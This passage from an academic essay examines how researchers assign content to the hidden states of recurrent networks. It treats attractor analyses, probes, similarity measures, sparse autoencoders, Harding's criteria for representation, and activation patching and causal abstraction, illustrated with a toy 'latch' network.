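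Pagan and colleagues classify the idealised version of this circuit as pure indirect input modulation, and the network of Mante and colleagues as pure selection vector modulation. But Langdon and Engel also found selection vectors in their networks, which they argue are a local, linear description of the inhibition. Both descriptions can be right, because the classification depends partly on which variable one treats as the state. Suppose a motion unit has an internal activation v and sends out v if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the colour context, inhibition holds v at −2. A motion pulse raises v to −1, but the unit still sends out 0. If the state is v, the unit responds to motion as usual but the response doesn't affect the rest of the network, which is a change in the recurrent dynamics. If the state is what the unit sends out, the unit doesn't respond, which is a change in the input.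 Pagan and colleagues say that Mante and colleagues used the first kind of variable and so could not have detected a change in the input.

### Following the whole path

Fixed-point analysis also misses the work that some networks do before they settle, or without ever settling. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick instead calculate, at each moment, how far the hidden state would have moved if an input had been slightly different:

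G(t) = ‖∂h(t)/∂u‖²,

where u is the strength of the input. In a network that they trained to judge one of two inputs depending on context, the state was at first about equally sensitive to both. By the time of the decision, its sensitivity to the irrelevant input had fallen sharply. So whether the network "contains" the irrelevant signal depends partly on when one looks.

They also prove that if a task's inputs vary in only m independent ways, the network's states lie on a surface with at most m + 1 dimensions, the extra one being time. With two inputs, any network's activity in a given context therefore lies on a surface with at most three dimensions, whatever the network has learned. If an experimenter varies only colour and motion, the states can vary systematically only with colour, motion or time, so we learn little about the network by finding those labels in its activity. How the surface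 stretches and shrinks is more informative because it depends on training.

### A line attractor for sentiment

The classic example in language is *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues. They trained several kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, to read a review one word at a time and classify it as positive or negative. All of the networks developed an approximate line attractor. Words such as "excellent" moved the state one way along the line, words such as "awful" moved it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The state's final position on the line determined how the network classified the review.

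A network that only adds up words would misread "not good". In a follow-up, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that words like "not" briefly push the state in other directions, which changes how the next few words move it along the line. Kyle Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, extended the analysis to more than two categories. The line became a surface with more dimensions, and they could predict its shape from simple word counts for each category of the training texts. Transformers and hybrids have since replaced such networks for most language tasks, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but they are still among the clearest examples of an attractor with a meaningful label.

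The dynamics show that the network keeps a running total along one line. If an engineer gave "snow" the input vector of "excellent" and made similar swaps for other weather words, the network would keep a running total of wintry words along the same line. The label "sentiment" therefore depends on which words move the state, which is a correlation with the input, and on the ratings the network learned to predict.

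Even then, the state's position along the line could be about the reviewer's opinion, the rating the reviewer gave or the balance of positive and negative words so far. These usually agree, but they can differ in a sarcastic review that begins "Wonderful, cold soup again". The word "wonderful" pushes the state towards the positive end, which is an error if the position is about the reviewer's opinion and correct if it is about the balance of words. Fixed-point analysis can't decide between these readings, because it finds the same line in either case. A teleosemantic account favours the opinion or the rating, because predicting the rating lowered the loss.

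### Lines and rings that are only approximate

These line attractors are all approximate, and there is a general reason for this. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, begin with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − wx₂]₊, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − wx₁]₊,

where [ ]₊ replaces negative values with 0. If w is exactly 1, every state in which the two values are non-negative and add up to 1 is a fixed point, so the pair has a line attractor. If w is 0.99, only one fixed point is left, near the middle. If w is 1.01, there are two attractors, one at each end, with a saddle between them. Almost any small change to a continuous attractor destroys it in some such way. Since training and biological synapses both involve constant small changes, it might seem that neither a brain nor a trained network could ever have one.

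After this change, the pair still stores a value almost as well. At w = 0.99, a disturbance that pushes the pair away from the old line halves in about 0.35 units of time, but one that moves it along the line takes about 69 units to halve. The state therefore returns quickly to near the line and then drifts slowly along it. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem from dynamical systems theory to show more generally that if a continuous attractor pulls in nearby states strongly enough, a sufficiently small change leaves an attracting surface of the same shape close to the original, with only a slow drift along it. The average error in the stored value after time t is at most t times the fastest drift. For example, if the drift is never faster than 0.1 degrees per step, the average error after 20 steps is at most 2 degrees.

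Such surfaces also appear in trained networks. LSTMs, GRUs and simpler recurrent networks were trained either to track a heading by adding up turns or to remember a target's position on a circle. Every successful network examined had a ring along which its state changed slowly. Most often the ring contained alternating stable points and saddles, though in some networks the activity kept cycling. Networks that did equally well over the 256 steps used in training could perform very differently over longer periods, because the state eventually drifts to a stable point and some rings have more of these than others.

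This bears on whether attractors are what carry content. Suppose a network's ring has eight stable points, at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, and the network must remember a heading of 30°. The state starts at 30° and drifts towards 45°, but so slowly that the network's output is still correct when it is read. If only attractors carried content, the network could never represent 30°. It would be more sensible to say that the position on the ring represents the heading, and that the drift gradually makes the representation inaccurate. The slowness of the drift explains how the state can hold a heading long enough to be useful. What the state holds is called a heading because the network learned to add up turns and output the result.

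### Inferring dynamics from limited data

Every unit of an artificial network can be observed, but neuroscientists record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a circuit. Some of them train a recurrent network to reproduce the recordings and analyse that network's fixed points instead. Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Observation Can Induce Mechanistic Mismatches in Data-Constrained Models of Neural Dynamics*, tested this procedure on simulated circuits whose workings they knew. The trained networks reproduced the activity of the observed units but sometimes had attractors that the original circuit lacked.

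A chain of 100 units shows how this can happen. At each step, every unit takes the value of the one before it, and the last unit's value is lost. Another unit, R, sums the chain. If a pulse of 1 enters the chain, R rises to 1, stays there for 100 steps, then drops to 0. An investigator who records only R, in trials of 50 steps, will see it rise with each pulse and then hold. The obvious model is a line attractor, h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t+1), allowing for a short delay, but the network has a single fixed point, with every unit at 0, and R has no connection to itself. Even the eigenvalues of the whole Jacobian could mislead, because they are all 0, which suggests that the network forgets immediately, although it remembers for 100 steps.

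The investigator is wrong about the mechanism but could still be right that R counts the pulses, since its value matches their number within a trial. In this case at least, the investigator didn't need to find the right attractor to label R.

Conversely, a model can predict what an animal will do without having the right dynamics. In a 2025 paper, neuroscientists analyzed recordings from the premotor cortex of two monkeys choosing between left and right. In their model, a hidden decision variable moves with some noise over a landscape of slopes and barriers until it reaches a boundary for one of the choices, and each neuron's firing rate depends on the variable's current value. They fitted the landscape and the neurons' response curves to half of the data and predicted the choices in the other half. When they replaced the curved landscape and response curves with straight-line approximations,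 the predictions were just as accurate. Accurate prediction of choices therefore does not identify the dynamics on individual trials. Averaging over trials can also hide the dynamics. In their simulations, changing the landscape and changing a neuron's response curve produced very similar average firing rates.

A unit that simply adds up its inputs, k(t+1) = k(t) + x(t+1), illustrates the first point when compared with the latch. If it starts at −1.25, the door's pulses of +2.5 and −2.5 move it between −1.25 and 1.25, so in ordinary use its sign matches the latch's and predicts the lamp perfectly. But after a stray input of 0.2, the adding unit stays at −1.05, while the latch returns to its lower state. Seven such inputs, well spaced, would turn on the lamp if the adding unit controlled it, but would leave the latch in its lower state.

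Telling the two apart requires disturbing the state and seeing whether it returns. Vyas and colleagues describe such an experiment in mice by Inagaki and colleagues. While the mice were waiting to make one of two movements, activity in a region of their motor cortex approached one of two stable states. When the experimenters briefly disturbed this activity with light, it usually returned to the same state, but occasionally it went to the other one, and the mouse then made the wrong movement. This is much better evidence for two separate basins than accurate prediction would be. The two states are still named after the movements that follow them.

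## Decoding methods and the covariance assumption

Most researchers who label the hidden states of a trained network record those states while the network processes many inputs, then look for properties of the inputs that correlate with them, without first finding the network's fixed points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early examples from 2015 and 2016, when researchers inspected individual units of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotations, brackets, negation or the length of a line.

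Suppose a unit, much like the latch, switches on at one quotation mark and off at the next. In most texts it is on exactly when the current word is inside a quotation, so "inside a quotation" is the natural label. But it is also on exactly when the number of quotation marks so far is odd. If a text mentions a 6" nail, the inch mark switches the unit on, and it stays on until the next mark. This is an error if the unit represents being inside a quotation, but not if it represents the number of marks being odd.

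Examples like this suggest an objection to decoding methods, which infer what a state is about from recordings:

1. Decoding methods label an activation with something it statistically depends on in a dataset.
2. Calling that label the activation's content assumes that statistical dependence fixes content.
3. In a multistable network, statistical dependence doesn't fix content.
4. Therefore, the labels can be wrong.

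If the argument is sound, much interpretability research assumes the covariance account and has the same problems. To assess the argument, we need to know how each method assigns its labels.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property from hidden states. An investigator collects hidden states and labels each with a property of the input that produced it, such as the current word's part of speech. The investigator then trains the probe on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes g(h) = softmax(Wh), where h is a hidden state, W is a matrix of learned weights, and softmax turns the scores Wh into probabilities. If the probe does well, investigators usually conclude, according to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that the probed model "has learned information relevant for the property".

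Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes the link with information precise. The probe's loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. The expected loss is never smaller than H(Z|h), the uncertainty about the property Z that remains once we know the hidden state, so

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z) − loss.

A probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The latch that matched the door 90% of the time carried about 0.53 bits about it. A probe that gives the matching answer a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.47 bits and recovers that figure. An overconfident probe that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.68 bits and gives a lower bound of only 0.32 bits. The latch is the same in both cases, so a low result may only mean that the probe is poor.

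This seems a good reason to use the best probe available, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) recommends. But the paper also points out that a language model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they cannot carry more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. Under a mild assumption, they carry exactly as much. This is awkward, because if content were only a matter of information, the model's processing would add nothing to it.

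Researchers often prefer linear probes, which can find only information that is easy to extract. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, explain that a flexible enough probe can memorise almost any set of labels, whatever network it reads. One check is to assign the labels at random and see whether the probe still learns them. However, networks are highly nonlinear, so a linear probe may miss information that later layers could use.

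In the earlier network with units c + m and c − m, let colour c and motion m each be +1 or −1. A linear probe can recover either one by adding or subtracting the units' values. It cannot recover whether colour and motion agree, because they agree in the states (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and disagree in (0, 2) and (0, −2), and no straight line separates the first pair from the second. A nonlinear probe can separate them perfectly. If a network represents whatever a probe can read from it, then whether this network represents agreement depends on which probe we use.

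*DirectProbe* (2021) adds that results can depend on how an investigator trains the probe and on its starting weights, and proposes instead studying the regions that each label occupies in the space of hidden states. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses the possibility that a property may be readable from something simpler than the hidden state, by measuring how much the hidden state improves on a chosen baseline. For the latch, one baseline is the present input. The input is 0 at most steps, so it hardly helps to predict whether the door is open, and the latch's state improves on it greatly. If the baseline is the sign of the last strong pulse, the state adds nothing in ordinary use, although the latch is what stores that sign.

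These controls help establish that a dependence is real and that a simple decoder can use it, but they don't help choose between "inside a quotation" and "an odd number of marks". A probe will do equally well on both labels until the data include a few inch marks. Probes therefore fit the objection's description of decoding methods well. The investigator also chooses the candidate labels in advance, so probing cannot reveal a property that nobody thought to test.

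### Comparing geometry and comparing dynamics

Representational similarity analysis, the kind of comparison that Laakso and Cottrell made between colour-sorting networks, uses the distances between states without labelling individual states. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of the concept of representation across several fields, explains that these distances are enough to predict how well a linear decoder could separate any two groups of the stimuli. If two systems have matching distances, they carry similar information in a similar format.

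Any labels come from the stimuli, so the method relies on dependence only indirectly. With recurrent networks, there is also the question of when to measure. Consider two networks of one unit each:

h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t+1), k(t+1) = x(t+1).

Two networks, each with one unit, start at 0 and receive a single input of 1, 2, 3 or 4. At that step, each unit's value equals its input, so the distances between states are the same in both networks and the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. At the next step, when the input is 0, the first unit keeps its value and the second returns to 0. The two networks have the same geometry when the stimulus arrives, but only the first can retain the stimulus.

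Dynamical similarity analysis compares how states evolve. For two linear systems that, without input, follow h(t+1) = Ah(t) and k(t+1) = Bk(t), one test is whether some reversible change of coordinates C turns one rule into the other, so that B = CAC⁻¹. Here A is 1 and B is 0, so no such C exists.

Two networks can also have the same dynamics and different geometry. Suppose each has two units, which lose 10% and 50% of their values per step, but the second unit's input weight is ten times larger in the second network. Three stimuli might put the first network in the states (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) and the second in (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 10). The pairwise distances between these states are 2, 1 and 2.24 in the first network and 2, 10 and 10.20 in the second. The correlation between the two sets of distances is about −0.32.

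Experiments on trained networks have produced similar disagreements, although the experimenters weren't comparing these two measures. Comparing shapes could group together all the slow rings that Ságodi and colleagues found, while comparing how the states evolve would separate the rings with stable points from those on which the activity keeps cycling. In a related result, Pagan and colleagues found that their networks could have similar average trajectories but respond differently to individual clicks.

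The dynamical comparison is the better guide to a multistable network's vehicles because it tracks where states lead, but it doesn't provide the vehicles' content. It would not distinguish the LSTM that tracked a simulation from the one that tracked an electronic circuit. Baker and colleagues say that a dynamical approach would require new definitions of "internal state" and "usability". For the latch, the internal state might be a basin, and its information might be usable if the latch stays in that basin until the lamp responds.

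### Features named from examples

Probing starts with a label and looks for it in the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder starts with the hidden states and leaves the labels until later. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a long list of features, few of which are active at once:

f = max(0, Wh + b), ĥ = Vf + c.

Here f is the list of feature activations, ĥ is the rebuilt state, and training sets the matrices W and V and the constants b and c. Training penalises errors in ĥ and the total activity in f. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) classes this kind of method as unsupervised feature learning, in which researchers first find features and then work out which concepts they correspond to. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models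 with billions of parameters.

Investigators usually name a feature by looking for what its most activating inputs have in common. Davies and Khakzar describe the same practice for individual neurons. Some researchers search a dataset for these inputs, while others generate an input that maximizes the activation.

For the latch, the features could be max(0, h) and max(0, −h). Subtracting the second from the first gives h exactly, and at most one is active at a time. To label the first feature, an investigator finds the moments when h is highest. After an ordinary pulse, h takes several steps to climb to its resting value, so its highest values occur long after the door opens. The current input is 0 by then, and the investigator has to look at earlier inputs to find a label.

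Suppose that slamming the door open sends a pulse of 4, which takes the latch straight to 0.970, slightly above its resting value. The feature is active whenever the door is open, however gently someone opened it. But if the dataset includes a few slams, the most activating moments will all come just after them, and the natural label will be "the door slammed open". Examining moderate activations as well would reveal the mistake. Generating an input to maximize the activation would help less, because larger positive pulses always bring h closer to 1, so the result would be a huge pulse that no door ever sends.

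The features also depend on the investigator's choices. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which different settings of the autoencoder produce more or fewer features, with finer or coarser meanings. Researchers have no principled way to choose between the results, and often treat this as a failure to find the network's true features. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct division, since one may be better for predicting a model's behaviour and another for controlling it. The latch's feedback is a good reason to divide its states at 0, but this reason comes from the dynamics, not from the inputs that activate a feature.

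An investigator can instead name a feature from its effects on the output. If a feature makes "is" more likely than "are", "singular subject" is a plausible label before anyone checks which sentences activate it. The survey of representation engineering describes a related method, which scores a model's outputs for a concept and uses the score to optimise an operator on the activations.

Output-based labels are a partial exception to the objection, because they don't come from what the activation depends on. They suit theories on which content depends on effects, such as Millikan's or conceptual role semantics. But they rely on a regular relation between state and output, and that relation can fit more than one label. The feature might be about the singular subject or about the word "is", and the latch's upper state would get the label "the lamp is on". Output-based labeling is also harder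 in recurrent networks, where a state may affect only later hidden states for a long time before it affects the output.

### Evidence of content

An investigator can derive a label entirely from statistical dependence and call it "content" without accepting the covariance account's claim that dependence fixes content. A correlation can be evidence of what a state is about without being what makes the state about it, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without believing that measles consists of having a rash.

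Informational theories explain why probes matter, as Goldstein and Levinstein say, but other theories can explain this too. On Shea's account, a state's content depends on a correlation that explains the system's success, so finding correlations is often a necessary first step toward identifying that content. A whole-system theorist can use a probe to learn how states for different inputs are arranged. Even someone who thinks the states have no content can use a probe to learn which inputs lead to which basin.

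The strength of the evidence does depend on the theory. On Millikan's account, the upper state in the security firm's buildings is about a thief, although only one opening in fifty involves one. If the latch always matches the door, the door is open half the time, and a thief is there for 2% of that time, the state carries 1 bit about the door and about 0.01 bits about a thief. A probe for thieves would make the fewest errors by always predicting that there was none. Nearly all the inputs that activated the state most would involve tenants or the postman. Someone who accepts Millikan's account should therefore expect decoding to miss contents of this kind.

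Davies and Khakzar state a strong form of the assumption behind probing, that a model represents a property if and only if one can consistently predict that property from its activations. Taken literally, this is a covariance account. They connect it with an influential argument, based on the accuracy of probes at different layers, that the early transformer BERT recognises surface features first, then grammar, then meaning.

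In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell made another strong claim when they trained probes to predict whether statements were true and described this as extracting a language model's "internal belief". According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that such probes had problems generalising, and that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it appropriately. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and tested whether changing the activations affected the output as expected. This approach is consistent with the view that a correlation is evidence of content but needs further support.

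Other writers are more careful. Barez and colleagues say that researchers still need to consider what they can legitimately conclude from finding information in a network. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the use of "representation" for something that stands for things in the world from a looser use that covers any internal pattern of activity. The objection therefore succeeds against some claims based on decoding methods, but not against the methods themselves.

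A covariance theorist will deny the premise that dependence fails to fix content in a multistable network, since on their theory dependence is what fixes content. But it is hard to deny the weaker premise that a dependence found in one dataset may disappear when the network starts in a different state.

An investigator might use a probe to test whether the latch represents the strength of a constant input. In each trial, the latch starts in its lower state and receives an input of either 0.5 or 0.6 for twenty steps. It settles at about −0.80 with the 0.5 input and near 0.99 with the 0.6 input, so a probe with its threshold at 0 identifies the input every time, including in held-out trials. But values above 0 indicate an input of 0.6 only because every trial starts in the lower state. If the latch starts in its upper state, it stays near 0.99 under both inputs, and the same probe is right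 only half the time.

A covariance theorist can agree that this label was wrong, because the dependence over all conditions differs from the dependence in the dataset. The investigator can correct this by varying the starting state and the earlier inputs as well as the present one, though less variation is necessary if the network forgets its starting state. But more varied data cannot separate two labels that coincide in every condition tested.

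So the labels can be wrong even if decoding methods don't assume a mistaken theory of content. Evidence can be misleading on any theory of content, and multistability creates particular ways for this to happen.

### Harding's criteria

Harding offers a way to test a label that goes beyond showing that a probe can find it. She proposes that the activations h(D) a system produces during a task D represent a property Z if they carry information about Z, the system uses that information to perform D, and an individual activation could misrepresent Z. She expects different theories of content to develop these three criteria differently, so she calls them building blocks and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

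The information criterion is met if some probe for Z achieves a low enough loss on new inputs. To test use, Harding divides the system into an earlier part that produces h and a later part that decodes it. Nobody knows how the later part reads Z, so she uses probes as stand-ins. These must be plausible models of the later part, for instance linear and no larger than they need to be. The investigator then makes a change a to the activation that makes every such probe less certain about Z,

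H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)),

while leaving the predictions for every other property Y almost the same,

D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0.

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the change worsens the output in the expected way, the system was using the information about Z.

It matters whether the output changes in the expected way, because almost any damage to a model can make its output worse. Suppose a model is completing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural brings both to 50%, that is evidence that the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" a 99% probability, the output may be worse, but the model still treats the subject as singular.

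To test for misrepresentation, the investigator pushes the activation towards the true label p_Z, so that

D_KL(p_Z ‖ g_Z(a(h))) < D_KL(p_Z ‖ g_Z(h)),

again leaving other properties alone. If this improves the output in the expected way, the original activation misrepresented Z. Harding's example is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If pushing an activation towards "noun" for "waltzes" makes the model more likely to accept the sentence, that activation had misrepresented the word as something other than a noun.

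Testing whether a network uses information by changing its state can give a false negative if the network is multistable. When the door is open and the latch's state h is 0.9575, moving h to 0.3 makes a reasonable probe less certain, but the lamp stays lit and h returns to 0.95 within four steps. The latch therefore appears not to use the information. Yet moving h to −0.05 would turn off the lamp and send the latch to its lower state. The result depends on whether the change crosses the boundary between basins of attraction, so a small change may have no effect on the output even if the system relies on the information.

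The test for misrepresentation helps decide whether h represents the door or the last strong pulse. Suppose static has flipped the latch while the door is shut. If Z is the state of the door, the correction moves h to the lower state, the lamp goes out and the porter stays in his office. This is an improvement, so h misrepresented the door. If Z is the sign of the last strong pulse, h is already right, and pushing it further in the same direction changes nothing.

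Neither correction strictly meets Harding's conditions, because any change to h that affects a probe for the door also affects a probe for the pulse. She accepts that real experiments can only approximate her tests. More importantly, the improvement depends on the task. If the lamp's job were to show the sign of the last pulse, turning it off would have made the output worse. Harding specifies in advance both the task and a measure of how good each output is, so her standard of error comes from a function rather than a correlation. She intends her criteria to suit teleosemantic and conceptual-role accounts.

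Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees that carrying information isn't enough for representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody's ink-related behaviour depends on the map. Yetman requires the information to contribute to robust behaviour, even if that behaviour is unsuccessful. Someone who always reads the map upside down will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. Similarly, if an electrician rewires the lamp to light when the latch is down, the porter will reliably go to the door when it is shut. The latch still seems to represent the door, although the porter could hardly do worse without the information it carries.

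### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues organise the ways researchers talk about representation into three levels:

- **Information (Level 1):** a state represents whatever it carries information about. Heart rate then represents excitement.
- **Usability (Level 2):** the information must be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both.
- **Use (Level 3):** the state must actually affect the system's later processing or behaviour.

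Harding's information criterion corresponds to the first level and her use criterion to the third. She has no separate criterion for usability, but she introduces it when she restricts the probes to plausible models of the rest of the system. Her test for misrepresentation belongs with use because it requires an intervention. Baker and colleagues also allow a weaker notion of error at the level of usability. For example, an electrical outlet might trigger the same response in a person's brain as a face. We can call this an error if we assume that the relevant task is to identify other people.

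The usability level also avoids the awkward result about sentences and hidden states. Processing cannot add information about a sentence's grammar, but it can make that information easier to use. For example, the retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder can recover it only after further processing in the brain.

The table places each method on both scales. Baker and colleagues assign linear decoding and representational similarity analysis to usability, and the other placements follow from their definitions.

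| Method | Source of the label | Harding's criterion | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted probe | Properties chosen in advance | Information | Information |
| Linear probe | Properties chosen in advance | Information | Usability |
| Representational similarity analysis | Stimuli presented to both systems | Information, indirectly | Usability |
| Dynamical similarity analysis | None | None directly | Unclear without new definitions |
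| Autoencoder feature named from inputs | Most activating examples | Information, informally | Information |
| Feature named from outputs | Effects on the output | Part of use | Use, if the effects are causal |
| Harding's interventions | A probe and a specified task | Use and misrepresentation | Use |

Baker and colleagues think each level suits different research, so they don't regard the higher levels as better. Someone building a brain-computer interface needs information in a usable format, whether or not the brain already uses it. Harding has the narrower aim of determining when a representation explains how a system performs a task, and the presence of information isn't enough for that.

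At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representation and at which they published. Some said they thought in terms of use but published claims about usability, or thought in terms of usability but published claims about information, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers who publish correlations already think representation involves more than correlation.

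Showing that a system uses a state doesn't establish what the state represents either. Researchers have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the brain, controls a frog's snap at prey. But they still disagree about what the activity there represents, as Baker and colleagues point out.

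## Intervention methods tested on recurrent models

Experimenters can intervene much more precisely on an artificial network than on a frog's optic tectum. They can set any activation to any value, run the network again and compare the outputs. This distinguishes a state that the network uses from one that merely correlates with something. Whether it also shows what the state represents depends on how researchers labeled it.

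### Patching, steering and causal abstraction

In activation patching, researchers run a network on two inputs, copy part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and check whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an interchange intervention and note that it uses only values the network reaches on actual inputs. For the latch, the door might open in one run and stay shut in the other. Copying the value 0.9575 from the first run into the second lights the lamp, so the value controls the lamp. But the runs also differ in whether the last strong pulse was positive, so the patch is equally good evidence that the value represents the pulse rather than the door.

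Steering moves a hidden state in a chosen direction, which often comes from a probe. If p is the probe's weight vector and p · h is its score for a label, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p · h).

Steering makes the smallest change to the network's state that raises the probe's score to at least α. If the output then changes as the label predicts, the network probably uses whatever varies along the probe's direction p. But the label came from correlations in the probe's training data. Steering can provide evidence against the label, but it can't distinguish between two labels that predict the same change in the output.

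Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm instead. The investigator writes down the steps that the network might be carrying out, with a variable for each intermediate result, and looks for a map from the network's states to the values of those variables. The algorithm describes the network correctly if interventions have matching effects in both:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the network after intervention i, H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. For simplicity, Geiger and colleagues assume no loops, but one can often remove a loop by giving each time step its own copy of the variables.

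A flip-flop and a toggle are two algorithms for the latch, each with one variable. In the flip-flop, a strong positive pulse sets the variable to 1, a strong negative pulse sets it to 0, and otherwise it stays the same. In the toggle, any strong pulse reverses it. If we map values of h above 0 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, both algorithms fit ordinary use, because positive and negative pulses alternate.

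An intervention can distinguish a toggle from a flip-flop. While the door is open, we set h to −0.9575 and wait for the door to shut. If the latch is a toggle, h should now go up, and if it is a flip-flop, h should stay down. The pulse of −2.5 takes h to about −0.9997, so the latch is a flip-flop. This counts against the label "the number of strong pulses so far is odd", which covariance had not ruled out. Sending two positive pulses in a row would have shown the same thing, but the intervention keeps the inputs in their usual pattern.

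The flip-flop's variable also gets part of its content from its role. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who sees two shapes and two faces and must say whether both pairs match or both differ. One variable in their algorithm compares the faces. If its inputs represent the two facial expressions, its place in the algorithm makes it represent whether those expressions are the same. If we force it to the wrong value, the final answer is wrong too.

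Causal abstraction, however, assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents. The latch's variable records which of two inputs came last, so its upper state is about a door if we describe those inputs as a door opening and shutting, and about pulses if we describe them as positive and negative pulses. So causal abstraction depends less on covariance than probing does, but it moves the distance problem to the network's inputs without solving it.

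Error is also a problem. Suppose a network makes the face comparison correctly except for one pair of expressions. Geiger and colleagues point out that an algorithm with that mistake written into it describes the network perfectly. On that description, the network never misrepresents anything. This is the disjunction problem again, with algorithms in place of correlations. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the mistake, may be more explanatory, particularly if the larger system tends to correct the mistake. The latch doesn't correct itself when static flips it, so simplicity is the only one of these reasons that applies there.

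### Maps that fit any algorithm

The choice of map matters as much as the choice of algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under a few further assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that at every layer some hidden state would produce each possible output. An unrestricted map can then work much like a lookup table. The hidden state identifies the input, so the map can pair each intervention on the algorithm with a hidden state that happens to give the required output. (The other assumptions are that the inputs can be listed and that the network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.)

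Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on real networks. In one experiment, language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the person receiving something. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interventions had the predicted effect 100% of the time in models of every size with random weights. After training, the algorithm could still be matched, less accurately, to the two smallest models, although they never learned the task. With a linear map, the match was nearly perfect only after the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained.

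This is a serious problem for the view that a state's role in an algorithm determines its content. A random network's states may carry information about the order of the names, as a covariance account allows, but nothing has given them the function of carrying it. If matching an algorithm's variables under some map were enough for content, the states would represent name order without having that function, and they would also represent the variables of every other algorithm that can be matched this way.

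Geiger and colleagues accept that these networks implement the algorithms in a minimal sense, because we can use the map to control the output. But they deny that every such match explains anything. A good explanation should let us predict what the network will do with new kinds of input, and they expect an artificial map to fail at this. They also emphasise how hard the maps were to learn. That was true of one algorithm Sutter and colleagues tried, for which accuracy stayed at about 50%, but not of the name-order algorithm. Their argument about new kinds of input is stronger, because the held-out examples in Sutter and colleagues' tests were of the same kind as the training examples.

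Another response is to allow only simple maps. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that a network's internal state contains a model of the world only if one can read the model from the state with a simple function, such as a linear one. The network has *learned* the model only if one can't read it equally simply from the input.

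For a recurrent network, the second condition depends on what counts as the input. The latch meets the condition if only the present input counts, because that input is usually 0 and carries little information about the door. But suppose the whole input history counts and the door was shut at the start. The pulses since then sum to 2.5 while the door is open and 0 while it is shut. A sum is a linear function, so on this reading the latch hasn't learned a model of the door. The present input seems the better choice, because a device without memory has no access to the sum.

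A recurrent network applies the same function F at every step, so we can also require the map to be the same at every step. This would exclude some lookup tables, but not those that recover the time step from the hidden state. Attractors also help because they undermine the assumption that different inputs leave different states. Strong pulses of different sizes soon leave the latch in almost the same state, so if the latch is noisy, no map can reliably distinguish them. Sutter and colleagues leave algorithms with loops to future work.

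### The size and timing of a change

Patching and steering, like Harding's test for use, can give a false negative if the change doesn't cross a boundary between basins. Whether it crosses one depends on the change's timing as well as its size. The table shows what happens when an investigator adds to h and then lets the latch run without input.

| Change | When | h just after the change | Where the latch settles |
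|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | In the settled lower state | −0.358 | Lower state |
| +1.1 | In the settled lower state | 0.142 | Upper state |
| +0.6 | One step after a closing pulse | 0.074 | Upper state |
| +0.6 | Two steps after a closing pulse | −0.183 | Lower state |
| +0.6 at three successive steps | From the settled lower state | −0.358, −0.014, 0.572 | Upper state |

Raising the settled lower state by 0.6 never lights the lamp, and h returns to −0.957 within five steps. Raising it by 1.1 turns the lamp on permanently.

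The smaller change can also work if it is made just as the door shuts. The closing pulse takes the latch from the upper state to −0.526, and the latch needs several more steps to settle. Adding 0.6 at that moment sends it back to the upper state, but one step later 0.6 is too small.

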